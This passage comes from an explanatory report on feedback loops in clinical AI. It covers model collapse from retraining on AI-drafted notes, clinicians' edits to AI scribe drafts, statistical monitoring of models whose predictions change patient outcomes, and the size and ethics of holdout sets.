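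The example exaggerates how quickly the finding would disappear, because the probabilities depend on context. A broken rib is much more likely in a report that has already described a fall.

Ordinary testing can miss the decline. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and 1 is a perfect score. In the repair experiments, the fourth-generation model scored 1.08 on its own text and 211.5 on real reports. A hospital whose recent records all came from the model would measure a perplexity close to 1.08. Similarly, a model that reads scans scores an AUROC of 1 when tested against labels copied from its own output.

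### How much real data the repairs needed

He and colleagues tested three fixes using radiology reports and artificial X-rays. They mixed real records into every generation's training data, increased the amount of artificial data up to fivefold, or filtered the mixture. The filter kept the artificial reports most similar to real ones and gave priority to the most unusual real reports, which are most likely to contain rare findings. The table gives the results for generation 4. The original model had a perplexity of about 5.4 on real reports.

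| Training data | Perplexity on real reports | Error in the patients' age distribution, artificial X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| No real data | 211.5 | 10.3 years |
| No real data, up to five times the volume | 346.6 | 10.0 years |
| 25% real | 8.2 | 10.5 years |
| 25% real, filtered | 8.1 | Not reported |
| 50% real | 6.8 | 8.6 years |
| 75% real | 6.2 | 7.6 years |

More artificial data did not help with the reports. It is less certain whether it did harm, because the spread around 211.5 was about as large as the figure itself.

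He and colleagues conclude that 50% to 75% real data may be necessary, with the most consistent protection at 75%. A smaller share can keep a model able to predict real reports without keeping its own reports varied. With 25% real data, nearly all of the damage measured by perplexity disappeared, but the model's reports used only 43 different words, fewer than the 62 with no real data. Filtering raised the count to 93 words, which is still very few, and made the artificial X-rays nearly as good as those from a mixture with 50% real data.

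A hospital would take years to reach these limits if it kept its old records. With ten years of clinician-written notes and the same volume of notes each year, clinician-written text would make up 77% of the total after three years of fully AI-written notes, and 50% after ten. If the developer trained only on the latest five years of notes, the share would reach zero after five years of AI-written notes. Performance was also worst in Adam and colleagues' simulations when the original records had dropped out of the training data.

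### What clinicians change

In most hospitals, a clinician reviews an AI draft before it enters the record. He and colleagues argue that this safeguard fails in practice because the text stays fluent as its content gets worse. Their evidence for this is thin. Two physicians edited 100 discharge summaries until they were acceptable, without knowing which generation had produced each one. They changed 57% of the text from the first generation, 65% from the second and about 88% from the last two. They evidently noticed that the later drafts were worse, and the experiment did not test what they would have missed on a busy day.

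Clinicians edit real AI drafts far less. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, followed 31 physicians who volunteered to use an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis. In the median note, the physician changed 9% of the words, and 14.9% of notes were not edited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, clinicians added 18,140 words to 248 notes but deleted only 2,274 of the 44,589 words the AI had written, so about 95% of the AI's wording went into the record.

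Editing was heavier at the University of California, Irvine. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, compared 71,173 sections of AI drafts with the final versions. Clinicians cut the total number of medical terms, both lay and professional, by 28% to 29%, but the number of different terms by only 2% to 4%. The drafts contained more than 13,000 different professional terms, so they had not been reduced to a few stock phrases, probably because each draft starts from a real conversation. The comparison does not include notes written without AI, which might have been even more varied.

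Most edits clinicians make to AI-drafted notes correct the medical content. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edits in 200 notes from Irvine. About 40% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medication and 26% diagnoses, with some edits in several categories. Only 7% concerned language and style. A model retrained on the final notes would therefore learn from many real corrections.

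Clinicians also correct how certain the drafts sound. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 Irvine clinicians for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* and heard that a spoken "possibly" could become a definite diagnosis in the draft. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, found edits that reflected the same concern. When clinicians reworded a passage, they added expressions of uncertainty to 4,803 sections that had none and removed them entirely from 3,135. The most common single swap was "likely" for "possibly". Without those edits, a later model could learn to state suspected diagnoses as facts.

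### What they leave in

Physicians at Davis rated 356 drafts. They found omissions in 18%, invented content in 11.5% and misattributed or inaccurate content from the conversation in 9.3%. In 5.3% of drafts, an error could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected it. If the drafts left unedited were as likely as the others to contain such an error, about 8 notes in 1,000 would enter the record unedited with one. The actual rate of such errors in the record could be lower, because physicians have less reason to edit good drafts, or higher, because they can edit a note and still miss the error.

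Review catches most errors but not all. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice what is missing. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one draft described a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of six physicians removed the false description, but the least experienced left it in.

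Some omissions matter less than others. The same emergency study found six omissions in 50 drafts, but physicians writing notes by hand left out the same item 58% of the time. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* reports that AI scribes most often omit patients' social circumstances, normal findings and reported symptoms. Missing normal findings are a problem for training data because, as with untested patients, the record does not show whether the clinician checked and found nothing or never checked.

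Clinicians who write notes themselves may record more than AI scribes do. Respiratory Therapy describes a US Veterans Health Administration study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the same five recorded visits. Blinded raters scored the clinicians' notes higher for every visit. No human edited the scribes' notes, so the study shows the note quality a hospital would lose if clinicians stopped reviewing them.

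### How review changes the loop

Human review can stop a rare finding from disappearing. In He and colleagues' loop, each model learns from the last one's output, so losses compound. A clinician, however, compares the draft with the patient, who has a broken rib whether or not earlier notes mentioned it. Suppose 1% of patients have a broken rib and clinicians restore it in 80% of the notes where the draft leaves it out. The record will then mention it for at least 0.8% of patients after any number of retrainings, though the frequency still settles below the true rate.

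This protection depends on how many omissions clinicians notice. No study here measured that share for rare findings, and it could be much lower than 80%. If clinicians noticed only 20% of omissions, the record could lose up to four in five cases of a rare finding, and a model retrained on it would give rare conditions far too little weight.

Another reason for caution about He and colleagues' figures is that several of their experiments used GPT-2, a small model released in 2019. Current systems are better. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large study in which AI reports on chest X-rays missed findings in 18.5% of ratings, against 17.8% for radiologists' reports. A better model should degrade less in each generation, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a current AI scribe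 and real edits. He and colleagues acknowledge that contamination in real hospitals may be more gradual than in their accelerated experiments.

### Marking AI text and protecting clinicians' notes

He and colleagues propose three minimum conditions for safe use: permanent tags on AI-generated content, a minimum share of verified clinician-written data in retraining, and a clinician's explicit approval of any AI-written document that goes to patients.

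*Clinical Model Autophagy* (Shih, 2026) proposes a "Data Purity Standard". Record software would attach a tamper-evident digital signature to every AI-assisted entry when the model drafts it, with no extra work for clinicians. Developers could then find and exclude these entries before training. Hospitals would also keep "Human Vaults", separate stores of final documents written without generative AI, such as pathology reports, tumour board summaries and signed discharge summaries. A hospital committee would control access and audit the contents, and developers would use the stores to train and recalibrate later models.

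Shih presents this as a precaution against a harm that Shih calls speculative. The argument relies heavily on He and colleagues' experiments, so it is not separate evidence that the danger is real. Shih lists several practical objections. Adding signatures to old record systems would be expensive, and hospitals use many systems that do not exchange data easily. Excluding AI-assisted entries would leave less data for training. Older clinician-written notes contain the prejudices of their time, which a protected store could preserve. Busy clinicians might approve documents for the store without checking them properly.

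The editing studies raise a further problem, because a label showing only that AI drafted a note would not distinguish a draft that a physician signed unread from one that a physician largely rewrote. Excluding all labeled notes from training would discard the physicians' corrections, which are the most useful part of the new data. The Irvine hospital system's audit trails preserve both the draft and the final text, so a developer there could identify which words came from the clinician. Unchanged words would remain as ambiguous as any other agreement with a model, because the clinician may have approved them or not read them.

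A store of unassisted notes could also become unrepresentative. In the emergency department study, only 9 of 40 senior doctors and 11 of 23 trainees used the scribe. The store would contain mostly the work of doctors who avoid the software, and their patients may differ from everyone else's. As more doctors adopt scribes, the store would receive fewer new notes and become outdated, which is the problem retraining is supposed to solve.

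Shih's definition of a clinician-written record also excludes only generative AI, so a discharge summary that a doctor typed by hand would qualify for the store even if a risk alert had prompted the treatment it describes.

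## Monitoring a model whose predictions change the outcomes

After deployment, a model's measured accuracy may fall because the model is failing or because treatment is working, and it may rise because the model has improved or because its predictions are self-fulfilling. A hospital that monitors a model needs a way to tell these causes apart.

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) applies the methods of hospital quality control to clinical AI. Hospital quality teams distinguish the ordinary scatter in any process (common-cause variation) from variation that indicates a change (special-cause variation). A successful alert looks like special-cause variation in the data, so standard monitoring would report a fault in a model that was working as intended.

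### The outcome that TREWS predicts

The main example in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis model from Johns Hopkins. TREWS estimates a patient's chance of developing septic shock with standard care alone. When the estimate is high, clinicians are more likely to order antibiotics, and no one can observe how the treated patients would have fared without them.

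The effect on outcomes may be large. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of TREWS with more than 590,000 patient encounters. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed, although patients who get a quick response may differ in other ways. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, linked sepsis alerts to a 19% lower risk of death. If the alerts caused even half of that reduction, about one in ten of the deaths that would have occurred without them would not appear in the records hospitals use to judge their models.

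The influence also changes over time. Clinicians' willingness to interact with TREWS depended on their earlier experience with it, so a hospital cannot measure the model's effect once and subtract it from later results. The standard care used as a reference point can change too. According to the interview study *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, one hospital used a rule-based sepsis alert before it adopted TREWS. Its older records therefore contain the effects of an alert.

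Researchers first called this problem confounding by medical intervention. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023), Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues renamed it "interfering medical interventions" because a prediction influences the outcome only through the treatment, so it is not strictly a confounder.

A model can also score well by picking up what clinicians already suspect. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the Epic Sepsis Model, which many health systems use, identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. The figure fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. A hospital that counts predictions made after staff have started to act will overrate such a model, even if the hospital correctly accounts for the effects of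 treatment.

### Judging the model on untreated patients

One remedy is to judge the model only on patients who did not get the extra treatment, since it could not have changed their outcomes. In the 1,000-patient example, suppose clinicians treat a random 80% of the 260 flagged patients and none of the unflagged patients.

| | All 1,000 patients, without treatment | The 792 untreated patients |
|---|---|---|
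| Deaths among flagged patients | 80 of 260 (31%) | 16 of 52 (31%) |
| Deaths among unflagged patients | 20 of 740 (3%) | 20 of 740 (3%) |
| Wrong predictions | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 56 of 792 (7%) |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The model is the same in both columns. Among untreated patients, its AUROC looks worse, but its error rate looks much better because most of the false alarms are in the treated group. Only the death rates for a given prediction stay the same.

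Statisticians call the error rate and the AUROC marginal measures because they average over all patients. The death rates are conditional measures because each applies only to patients with a particular prediction. Feng and colleagues propose monitoring conditional measures. For a model that gives a yes-or-no flag, these are the positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who have the outcome) and the negative predictive value (the share of unflagged patients who do not). For a risk score, the measure is the calibration curve, which shows the observed risk at each level of predicted risk.

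This works if, among patients with the same score, the treatment decision A is independent of Y(0), the outcome they would have had without treatment. Statisticians call this conditional exchangeability.

Doctors rarely decide from a score alone. Suppose they recognise the sickest flagged patients at the bedside, so that the 208 they treat include 72 of the 80 who would die without treatment. Only 8 of the 52 untreated flagged patients then die, or 15%, and the model appears to overestimate risk by a factor of two. If doctors chose partly by age, the hospital could adjust for that by comparing patients of the same age with the same score, but it cannot adjust for a bedside impression that nobody recorded.

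Feng and colleagues offer an alternative assumption, that the bias in who goes untreated stays constant over time. In the example, untreated flagged patients die 16 percentage points less often than flagged patients as a whole would without treatment. If the death rate among the untreated patients later rises from 15% to 25% and that gap stays the same, then all flagged patients' risk of dying without treatment has also risen by 10 points. The hospital can then tell that something has changed, though it still does not know how accurate the model is.

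This could hold if doctors treat everyone they are already worried about, whatever the score, and the model only leads them to treat additional patients. It could fail if a doctor withholds treatment because of a reassuring score. Hospitals cannot check either assumption from their records.

### Weighting by the chance of treatment

A hospital that wants to keep using the AUROC can instead correct it by weighting. Each untreated patient gets a weight of 1 divided by the probability that a similar patient goes untreated. In the example, that probability is 0.2 for flagged patients, so each of the 52 untreated flagged patients counts five times. The 52 patients then count as 260, their 16 deaths count as 80, and the AUROC returns to 0.80.

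The hospital has to estimate these probabilities, which shift as clinicians' trust in the model changes. Weighting also requires every kind of patient to have some chance of going untreated, a condition called positivity. If doctors treated 99% of flagged patients, only two or three would be left untreated, and each would count 100 times, so a single death among them would add 100 deaths to the estimate. This problem gets worse as clinicians follow the model more closely, which they are likely to do if the model is better.

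### How a control chart accumulates evidence

A few unexpected deaths prove little, so hospitals need a rule for when to act. Feng and colleagues adapt the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a tool from industrial quality control. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The hospital records outcomes for an initial group of untreated patients, during a period when it assumes the model is stable.
2. It uses these outcomes to estimate the observed risk at each score.
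3. For every new untreated patient, it subtracts the expected risk from the outcome, which is 1 or 0.
4. It adds up these differences from each possible starting point to the present and keeps the largest total, whether positive or negative.
5. If the total exceeds a control limit, the chart raises an alarm and staff look for the cause.

For flagged patients with an expected risk of death of 0.31, each death adds 0.69 to the total and each survivor subtracts 0.31, so the total stays near zero on average if that risk is correct. If the true risk rises to 0.41, the total grows by about 0.10 per patient on average. It reaches about 10 after 100 patients, with random scatter of about 5, and about 40 after 400 patients, with scatter of about 10.

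The control limit comes from simulating many sequences of outcomes in which nothing changes. It keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period at a chosen level, such as 10%. The chart keeps updating its estimate of the baseline, but compares each patient only with an estimate from earlier patients.

Clinicians' trust in a model can delay the detection of changes in patients' risk. In one set of simulations, the risk changed most among patients with the highest scores. The more closely the simulated clinicians followed the model, the fewer of these patients went untreated, and the longer the monitoring chart took to detect the change. A chart that used weighting did worse, and at high trust it failed to detect the change, even though the researchers gave it the exact probabilities of treatment, which no hospital would know.

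A chart of untreated patients could also detect a bad update. In the example where the advice alternates, retraining lowers the score of patients with a 0.40 risk to 0.20, and doctors stop treating them. The chart's total then grows by an average of 0.20 per patient, so an alarm would probably come within a few dozen patients. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, the earlier version of the 2024 paper, count both a failed update and a change in the patients as reasons for alarm. The chart could not have warned the hospital before the update, because doctors were treating all the patients in this group and the chart had no data on them.

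### A test on nausea after surgery

Feng and colleagues tried their chart on records of 2,434 patients from the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a model on data from January 2018 to May 2019 to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, which doctors can prevent with medication, and left the model unchanged after that. They used the first 200 patients as the baseline and started monitoring in mid-December 2019, with a 20% chance of a false alarm.

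The chart raised an alarm in late 2020, about a year after monitoring began. A Bayesian method, which continually updates the probability that a change has occurred, raised one at around the same time. Nobody knows when the model's calibration began to worsen, so the delay can't be measured. The researchers list several possible causes of the worsening: the department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and COVID-19 had affected many patients' health.

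The change in drug practice complicates the result because doctors may have begun to choose patients for the drugs differently. That would also have changed the untreated group, and the chart could have raised an alarm even though the risk without treatment stayed the same. The researchers assumed conditional exchangeability, which rules this out, but no one can confirm that assumption from the records.

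When they instead retrained the model continually and monitored it from October 2020, neither method raised an alarm, and the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.59. Both figures are low, and a poor model can be well calibrated if it gives nearly everyone the average risk. The test also used past records, so the model never influenced these patients' care. The test shows that the chart can work on hospital data with uneven treatment, but not how the chart performs when a model guides treatment decisions.

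### Three standards for the same model

Feng and colleagues (2023) compared different things that a chart could monitor. Their example is a model that predicts readmission within 30 days of leaving hospital. The doctor sees the prediction and decides whether to book a follow-up appointment within five days. The model predicts the risk with and without the appointment, so the hospital can check both predictions.

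| What the chart checks | If the hospital assigns appointments at random | If doctors decide |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | Needs positivity | Needs positivity, conditional exchangeability and a first phase to learn whom doctors treat |
| Predictive values in each subgroup | Needs positivity | Needs the same as for average predictive values |
| Whether predicted risks are too extreme in any subgroup | Needs neither | Needs conditional exchangeability |

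The researchers simulated a sudden change in patients' risk after 500 patients. They ran 12 versions, varying the size of the change, the patients affected and the treatment option. Checking for extreme predictions was consistently the most powerful of the methods that adjust for treatment. Its results are harder to interpret, because an alarm may come from one very small subgroup or from a model that was poorly calibrated from the start.

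A chart that ignored the doctors' influence gave inconsistent results. It detected the change fastest when every patient was affected, but partly because of a separate, earlier drop in positive predictive value. That drop occurred when the model went into use, because follow-up appointments were preventing readmissions. In other versions, this chart was among the slowest.

Random assignment sped up detection when the risk changed for patients with an appointment, because it gave more patients appointments than doctors would have. It slowed detection when the risk changed for patients without one, because it moved some of them into the appointment group. The researchers conclude that checking for extreme predictions in ordinary records is a reasonable choice for this model.

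Adjusting for treatment does not remove all of a model's influence on outcomes. Feng and colleagues note that a hospital may be quicker to readmit emergency patients whom the model previously rated as high-risk. The prediction then affects the label directly, and the model's measured accuracy rises whether or not the patient had an appointment.

### Withholding alerts at random

A hospital can avoid most of these assumptions by withholding the prediction from clinicians for some randomly chosen patients. In their article on quality improvement, Feng and colleagues call this the best approach statistically but say that its ethics need examination.

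The ethical problem is smaller when the alert only discourages an unnecessary test, as in the study by Corbin and colleagues. To correct for the skipped tests, they propose withholding a random share of the alerts, so that the laboratory still runs some of those tests. They would weight each of these results by 1 divided by the probability of withholding an alert.

If 4,000 of 10,000 orders trigger an alert and the hospital withholds 5% of the alerts, it gets 200 results from those orders, and each counts 20 times. Results from the other 6,000 orders count once. The hospital knows the weights exactly because it chose the probability of withholding an alert. It could instead estimate how often clinicians accept alerts, but Corbin and colleagues reject this because acceptance probably depends on things the record does not contain. For the same reason, they ignore results from tests that clinicians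 ordered despite an alert.

In simulations on the Stanford test data, the weighted AUROC matched the true AUROC on average at every withholding rate from 1% to 99%. The estimates vary more between runs at low rates, because only 200 results represent 4,000 at a 5% rate, and only 40 do at 1%. The simulation assumed that clinicians always followed the alerts, but the correction does not depend on this.

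Corbin and colleagues also used artificial data to test which measures go wrong when labels are missing. Their model's true AUROC was 0.84, but the measured AUROC was 0.68 when difficult cases were more likely to have a label and 0.91 when easy cases were. The calibration curve stayed correct both times, which supports monitoring calibration when whether a label is missing depends only on recorded features. When the chance of having a label depended on the result itself, the AUROC was correct and the calibration curve was wrong. A hospital therefore has to know why labels are missing before it can choose a measure.

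Withholding a sepsis alert is riskier, and it shows what happens without the alert, whereas the charts of untreated patients are meant to show what happens without the treatment. A doctor who sees no alert may still notice that the patient is ill and give antibiotics. TREWS predicts the risk under standard care alone, so withholding alerts would make it appear to overestimate risk whenever doctors gave extra treatment on their own initiative.

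### Monitoring without outcomes

Some outcomes take months to appear, and a hospital may want a warning sooner. Feng and colleagues suggest monitoring an earlier outcome, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. Other methods don't use outcomes.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) present a monitoring method called D3M in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. Training produces a main model and a range of slightly different versions that also fit the data plausibly. Using patients set aside from training, the developer samples some of these versions and records the largest share of predictions on which any of them disagrees with the main model. The developer repeats this many times to learn what level of disagreement is normal. After deployment, the hospital calculates the same figure for new patients. Unusually high disagreement suggests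 that these patients differ from those the model was trained on.

The researchers tested D3M on a model that predicts death within 14 days for patients on general medical wards. They trained the model on data from before 2018 and monitored it in half-year periods. The model's accuracy hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with progressively more older patients, accuracy fell and D3M detected the drop. D3M was less reliable with small samples. On a heart disease data set, it detected a known decline 69% of the time with 50 patients, and this rate varied widely between runs.

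D3M cannot detect a feedback loop caused by changed outcomes, because it never uses outcomes. Its mathematical guarantee assumes that a patient with given features would have the same label before and after deployment, and an averted death violates this assumption. If treatment saved every flagged patient, D3M would give the same result as if it had saved none. D3M could react to a side effect of deployment, such as the more frequent vital-sign measurements after CHARTwatch went live, but its alarm would not show whether outcomes had changed.

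Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal tests with known error rates. They cite a review that found post-deployment monitoring plans for only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools. They distinguish two kinds of change. Covariate shift is a change in patients' features, which a hospital can test for without labels. Concept drift is a change in how features relate to outcomes, and detecting it requires labels. They also propose testing whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount.

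This would be an improvement for many hospitals, but knowing the error rate does not solve the problem of the model influencing outcomes. A test for concept drift compares recorded outcomes from before and after deployment, so it would correctly detect that successful alerts had changed the relationship between patient data and outcomes. The result would not show whether the hospital should repair the model or leave it alone. When labels are scarce, Dolin and colleagues suggest substitutes such as billing codes or earlier outcomes, but the model may have influenced those too.

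### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose testing for the influence itself. Before a model exists, the researcher gives each person a random yes-or-no prediction, waits for the outcomes and compares the two groups. The predictions are random, so the groups should be alike in every other way, and a significant difference in outcomes means that predictions affect them. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

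N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²],

where a and b are the outcome rates in the two groups and 3.84 is the threshold for significance at the 5% level.

Suppose an alert prevents one death in ten, reducing mortality from 10% to 9%. The formula gives about 6,600 patients per group, but a trial of that size would miss the effect about half the time because an average result would only just reach significance. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting the effect requires about 13,500 patients per group. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the number of people available, and many clinical effects could be in this category.

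The test also has an ethical problem, because it would give some doctors a prediction that a dying patient was safe. The paper's tests on medical data sets used only simulated effects. Its one real example comes from a fashion website that placed items at random positions on the page. The position stood in for a prediction and a click for the outcome. The test found an effect in the men's data, but detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000.

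The basic test compares averages, so it can find no difference even when predictions harm some patients. If a positive prediction saves some patients and harms as many others, the two effects cancel out.

### Which methods can detect a feedback loop

The table applies these methods to three feedback loops: correct alerts prevent deaths, false alarms cause deaths, and clinicians copy the model's reading of a scan into the record.

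| Method | Alerts prevent deaths | False alarms cause deaths | Clinicians copy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded accuracy, unadjusted | Model appears to get worse | Model appears to improve | Model appears nearly perfect |
| Charts of untreated patients | Work if the assumptions hold | Work if the hospital records who received palliative care | Do not work |
| Randomly withheld output | Works, with less precision | Works, with less precision | Works if the withheld cases get an independent reading |
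| D3M | Detects only changed inputs | Detects only changed inputs | Detects only changed inputs |
| Random predictions | Detect the influence | Detect the influence | Detect the influence |

Charts of untreated patients can't be used to monitor the model in the last column, because every label there comes from someone who saw the model's output. Showing clinicians random predictions does work, because the clinician's reading can serve as the outcome. The radiology experiments with planted errors were tests of this kind. They needed far fewer cases than a mortality trial would, because the advice changed the readings so often.

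Charts of untreated patients are meant to remove the loop's effect so that the hospital can judge the model, and D3M receives no information about the loop, so neither measures it. Adam and colleagues proposed a true-positive-rate test that targets the loop, but only the part in which false alarms become labels.

A hospital can measure the model's accuracy and detect its influence by withholding its output from clinicians for randomly chosen patients and comparing those patients with others whose clinicians saw it. In the 1,000-patient example, the AUROC would be 0.80 without the output, 0.96 with it if every false alarm was fatal, and 0.79 with it if alerts saved lives. With 1,000 patients in the withheld group, the margin of error would be about ±0.05, so the hospital would notice the rise to 0.96 but not the fall to 0.79.

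## Ways to retrain despite the model's influence

A hospital can train a model's successor on the records of a holdout set, a group of patients whose doctors never see the model's output. Liley and colleagues raised this idea when they described how updating goes wrong. The same records can also help the hospital monitor the current model. Other approaches show the output for every patient and look elsewhere for information free of the model's influence, such as an opinion the clinician gave beforehand, a biopsy, or an estimate of what would have happened without treatment. Dropping the patients whom the old model flagged was the best repair in Adam and colleagues' simulations. It needs no new data but discards the patients who matter most for training a risk model.

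### How large a holdout set should be

A hospital can form a holdout set by picking patients at random and hiding the model's score from their doctors. These patients can still receive any treatment. The developer trains the next version only on their records, so that version estimates the risk under ordinary care without a score, as the original did. Patients who had a score but went untreated cannot serve as the holdout set, because doctors chose whom to leave untreated.

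A small holdout set produces a poor model, while a large one denies many patients a useful score. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, write the total cost as

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

Here N is the number of patients between two updates and n is the number in the holdout set. The average cost per patient is k₁ without a score and k₂(n) with a score trained on n patients. The cost can be anything the hospital wants to reduce, such as deaths.

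Suppose N is 100,000. Without a score, 100 in every 1,000 patients die, and with the best possible score 92 would die, as in the earlier hospital where one correct alert in ten saved a life. Suppose also that a score trained on n patients results in 8,000/n more deaths per 1,000 patients than the best one, so a score trained on 1,000 patients is no better than none. The table counts extra deaths relative to the best possible score.

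| Patients in the holdout set | Extra deaths among them | Extra deaths among everyone else | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | 792 | 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 40 | 152 | 9,392 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 72 | 9,352 |
| 20,000 | 160 | 32 | 9,392 |
| 50,000 | 400 | 8 | 9,608 |

In this example, the best holdout set has 10,000 patients. A set that is too large does less harm than one that is too small by the same number. Compared with holding out 10,000 patients, holding out 5,000 leads to 40 more deaths and holding out 15,000 leads to about 13 more.

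When a model's error is inversely proportional to the number of training records, as it is here, the best holdout size grows with the square root of the number of patients. With 400,000 patients, the best holdout set would be 20,000, or 5% of them instead of 10%. With 4,000 patients, about as many as St. Michael's treated in the 19 months after CHARTwatch went live, it would be 2,000, or half of them. Holdout sets are therefore much better suited to a score used across a whole region than to one that a single hospital built for its own wards.

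Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied their method to ASPRE, a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Aspirin can lower the risk. The researchers assumed 80,000 pregnancies a year, an update to the score every five years, and aspirin for the 10% of women with the highest scores. The best holdout set had about 10,300 of the 400,000 women, or 2.6%. A method that assumes less about how accuracy improves with more data gave about 13,300, with almost the same expected number of cases (8,164 instead of 8,172). On the paper's figures, the 10,300 women would have roughly 17 more cases of pre-eclampsia than if their doctors had seen the score.

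These numbers are only illustrative, because the researchers did not have the ASPRE data and estimated the learning curve from synthetic records. Their calculation also seems to contain an error. Aspirin cuts risk by 37%, so treated women's risk should be multiplied by 0.63, but the printed formula multiplies it by 0.37. This overstates both the benefit of the score and the harm of withholding it.

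Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also prove a more general result, assuming that the true risk drifts over time and that a score's benefit depends on its accuracy. Under these assumptions, the excess cost of never updating the score, or of retraining it on influenced data, grows at least in proportion to the population size, N. With a holdout set and suitably frequent updates, the excess cost can grow as slowly as N^(2/3), so a population 1,000 times larger would have 100 times the excess cost. The theorem describes very large populations and does not show that a holdout set is worthwhile for one hospital.

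Hiding the score does not always remove its influence. A doctor who sees scores for most patients may learn which features raise them and judge patients in the holdout set by those features. A hospital can reduce this problem by giving some doctors only holdout patients or by withholding the score from whole wards.

### Whether it is ethical to withhold a score

Doctors should use the best information they have for the patient in front of them, and a holdout set prevents this for some patients in order to benefit future ones. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) explains why the usual defence of clinical trials does not apply to holdout sets. A trial can assign treatments at random because nobody yet knows which is better. Once a score has proved useful, that uncertainty is gone, and until then there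 is little reason to use it.

The main defense of holdout sets is that never updating the model, or retraining it on influenced data, also harms patients. A holdout set limits the harm to a known group of patients, whose doctors work without the model but can still examine them and prescribe anything they otherwise would.

How defensible a holdout set is depends on the model. Chislett and colleagues consider one defensible for SPARRA, which gives Scottish GPs a monthly estimate of each patient's risk of an emergency admission in the next year. The score is a small part of a GP's decision, and any harm from withholding it would probably be slow and minor. The Epic Sepsis Model updates its estimate every 15 minutes for patients who may need treatment within that time and may be too ill to consent. Chislett and colleagues say that a holdout set there would be a gross violation of research ethics,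 with or without consent. They also note that the more harm it does to withhold a score, the more harm an inaccurate score does, so clean data is hardest to get for the models that most need it.

Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, and a model trained on them may work badly for everyone else. Recruiting them would also take a lot of staff time. *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* (Chen, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of fluid restriction run entirely inside a London hospital's record system. An alert asked doctors to enrol each eligible patient. It appeared 1,191 times to 216 clinicians, who enrolled 23 of 145 patients (16%). On days when doctors saw this alert, they also saw a median of 28 others. At that enrolment rate, a holdout set of 10,000 would need more than 60,000 eligible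 patients. Software that chose patients automatically would avoid the alerts, but then nobody would ask for consent.

Another option is to randomise whole hospitals or regions, so that everyone in one place receives the same care. Doctors without the score then cannot learn from it. But care depends on where a patient lives, and a handful of hospitals may not represent the rest.

A staggered rollout may be the easiest version to defend. In a stepped-wedge trial, sites start using the model in random order until all of them have it. Chislett and colleagues cite a trial of this kind in Welsh primary care, for a score that predicts emergency admissions. Few health systems can install software everywhere on the same day, so the last sites lose little by waiting. Until they join, their records are free of the model's influence, but no such records remain to be collected once every site has it.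 If the health system later introduces an update in stages, the waiting sites' records will still reflect the influence of the old version. Balcarcel and colleagues add that cluster-randomised trials can take several years, by which time patients and practice may have changed enough to make the model outdated.

### Asking for the clinician's opinion first

If the label is a clinician's reading of a scan, the hospital can get a label the model didn't influence and still give every patient the benefit of the model's output. The clinician records an opinion, and the software saves it before showing the model's output. The developer then trains on the saved opinion.

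*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of showing AI output to 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. The radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output immediately, and eight had to give a provisional answer first. The feedback loop was a practical concern for Mars, which had already used the AI to help radiologists label new training data.

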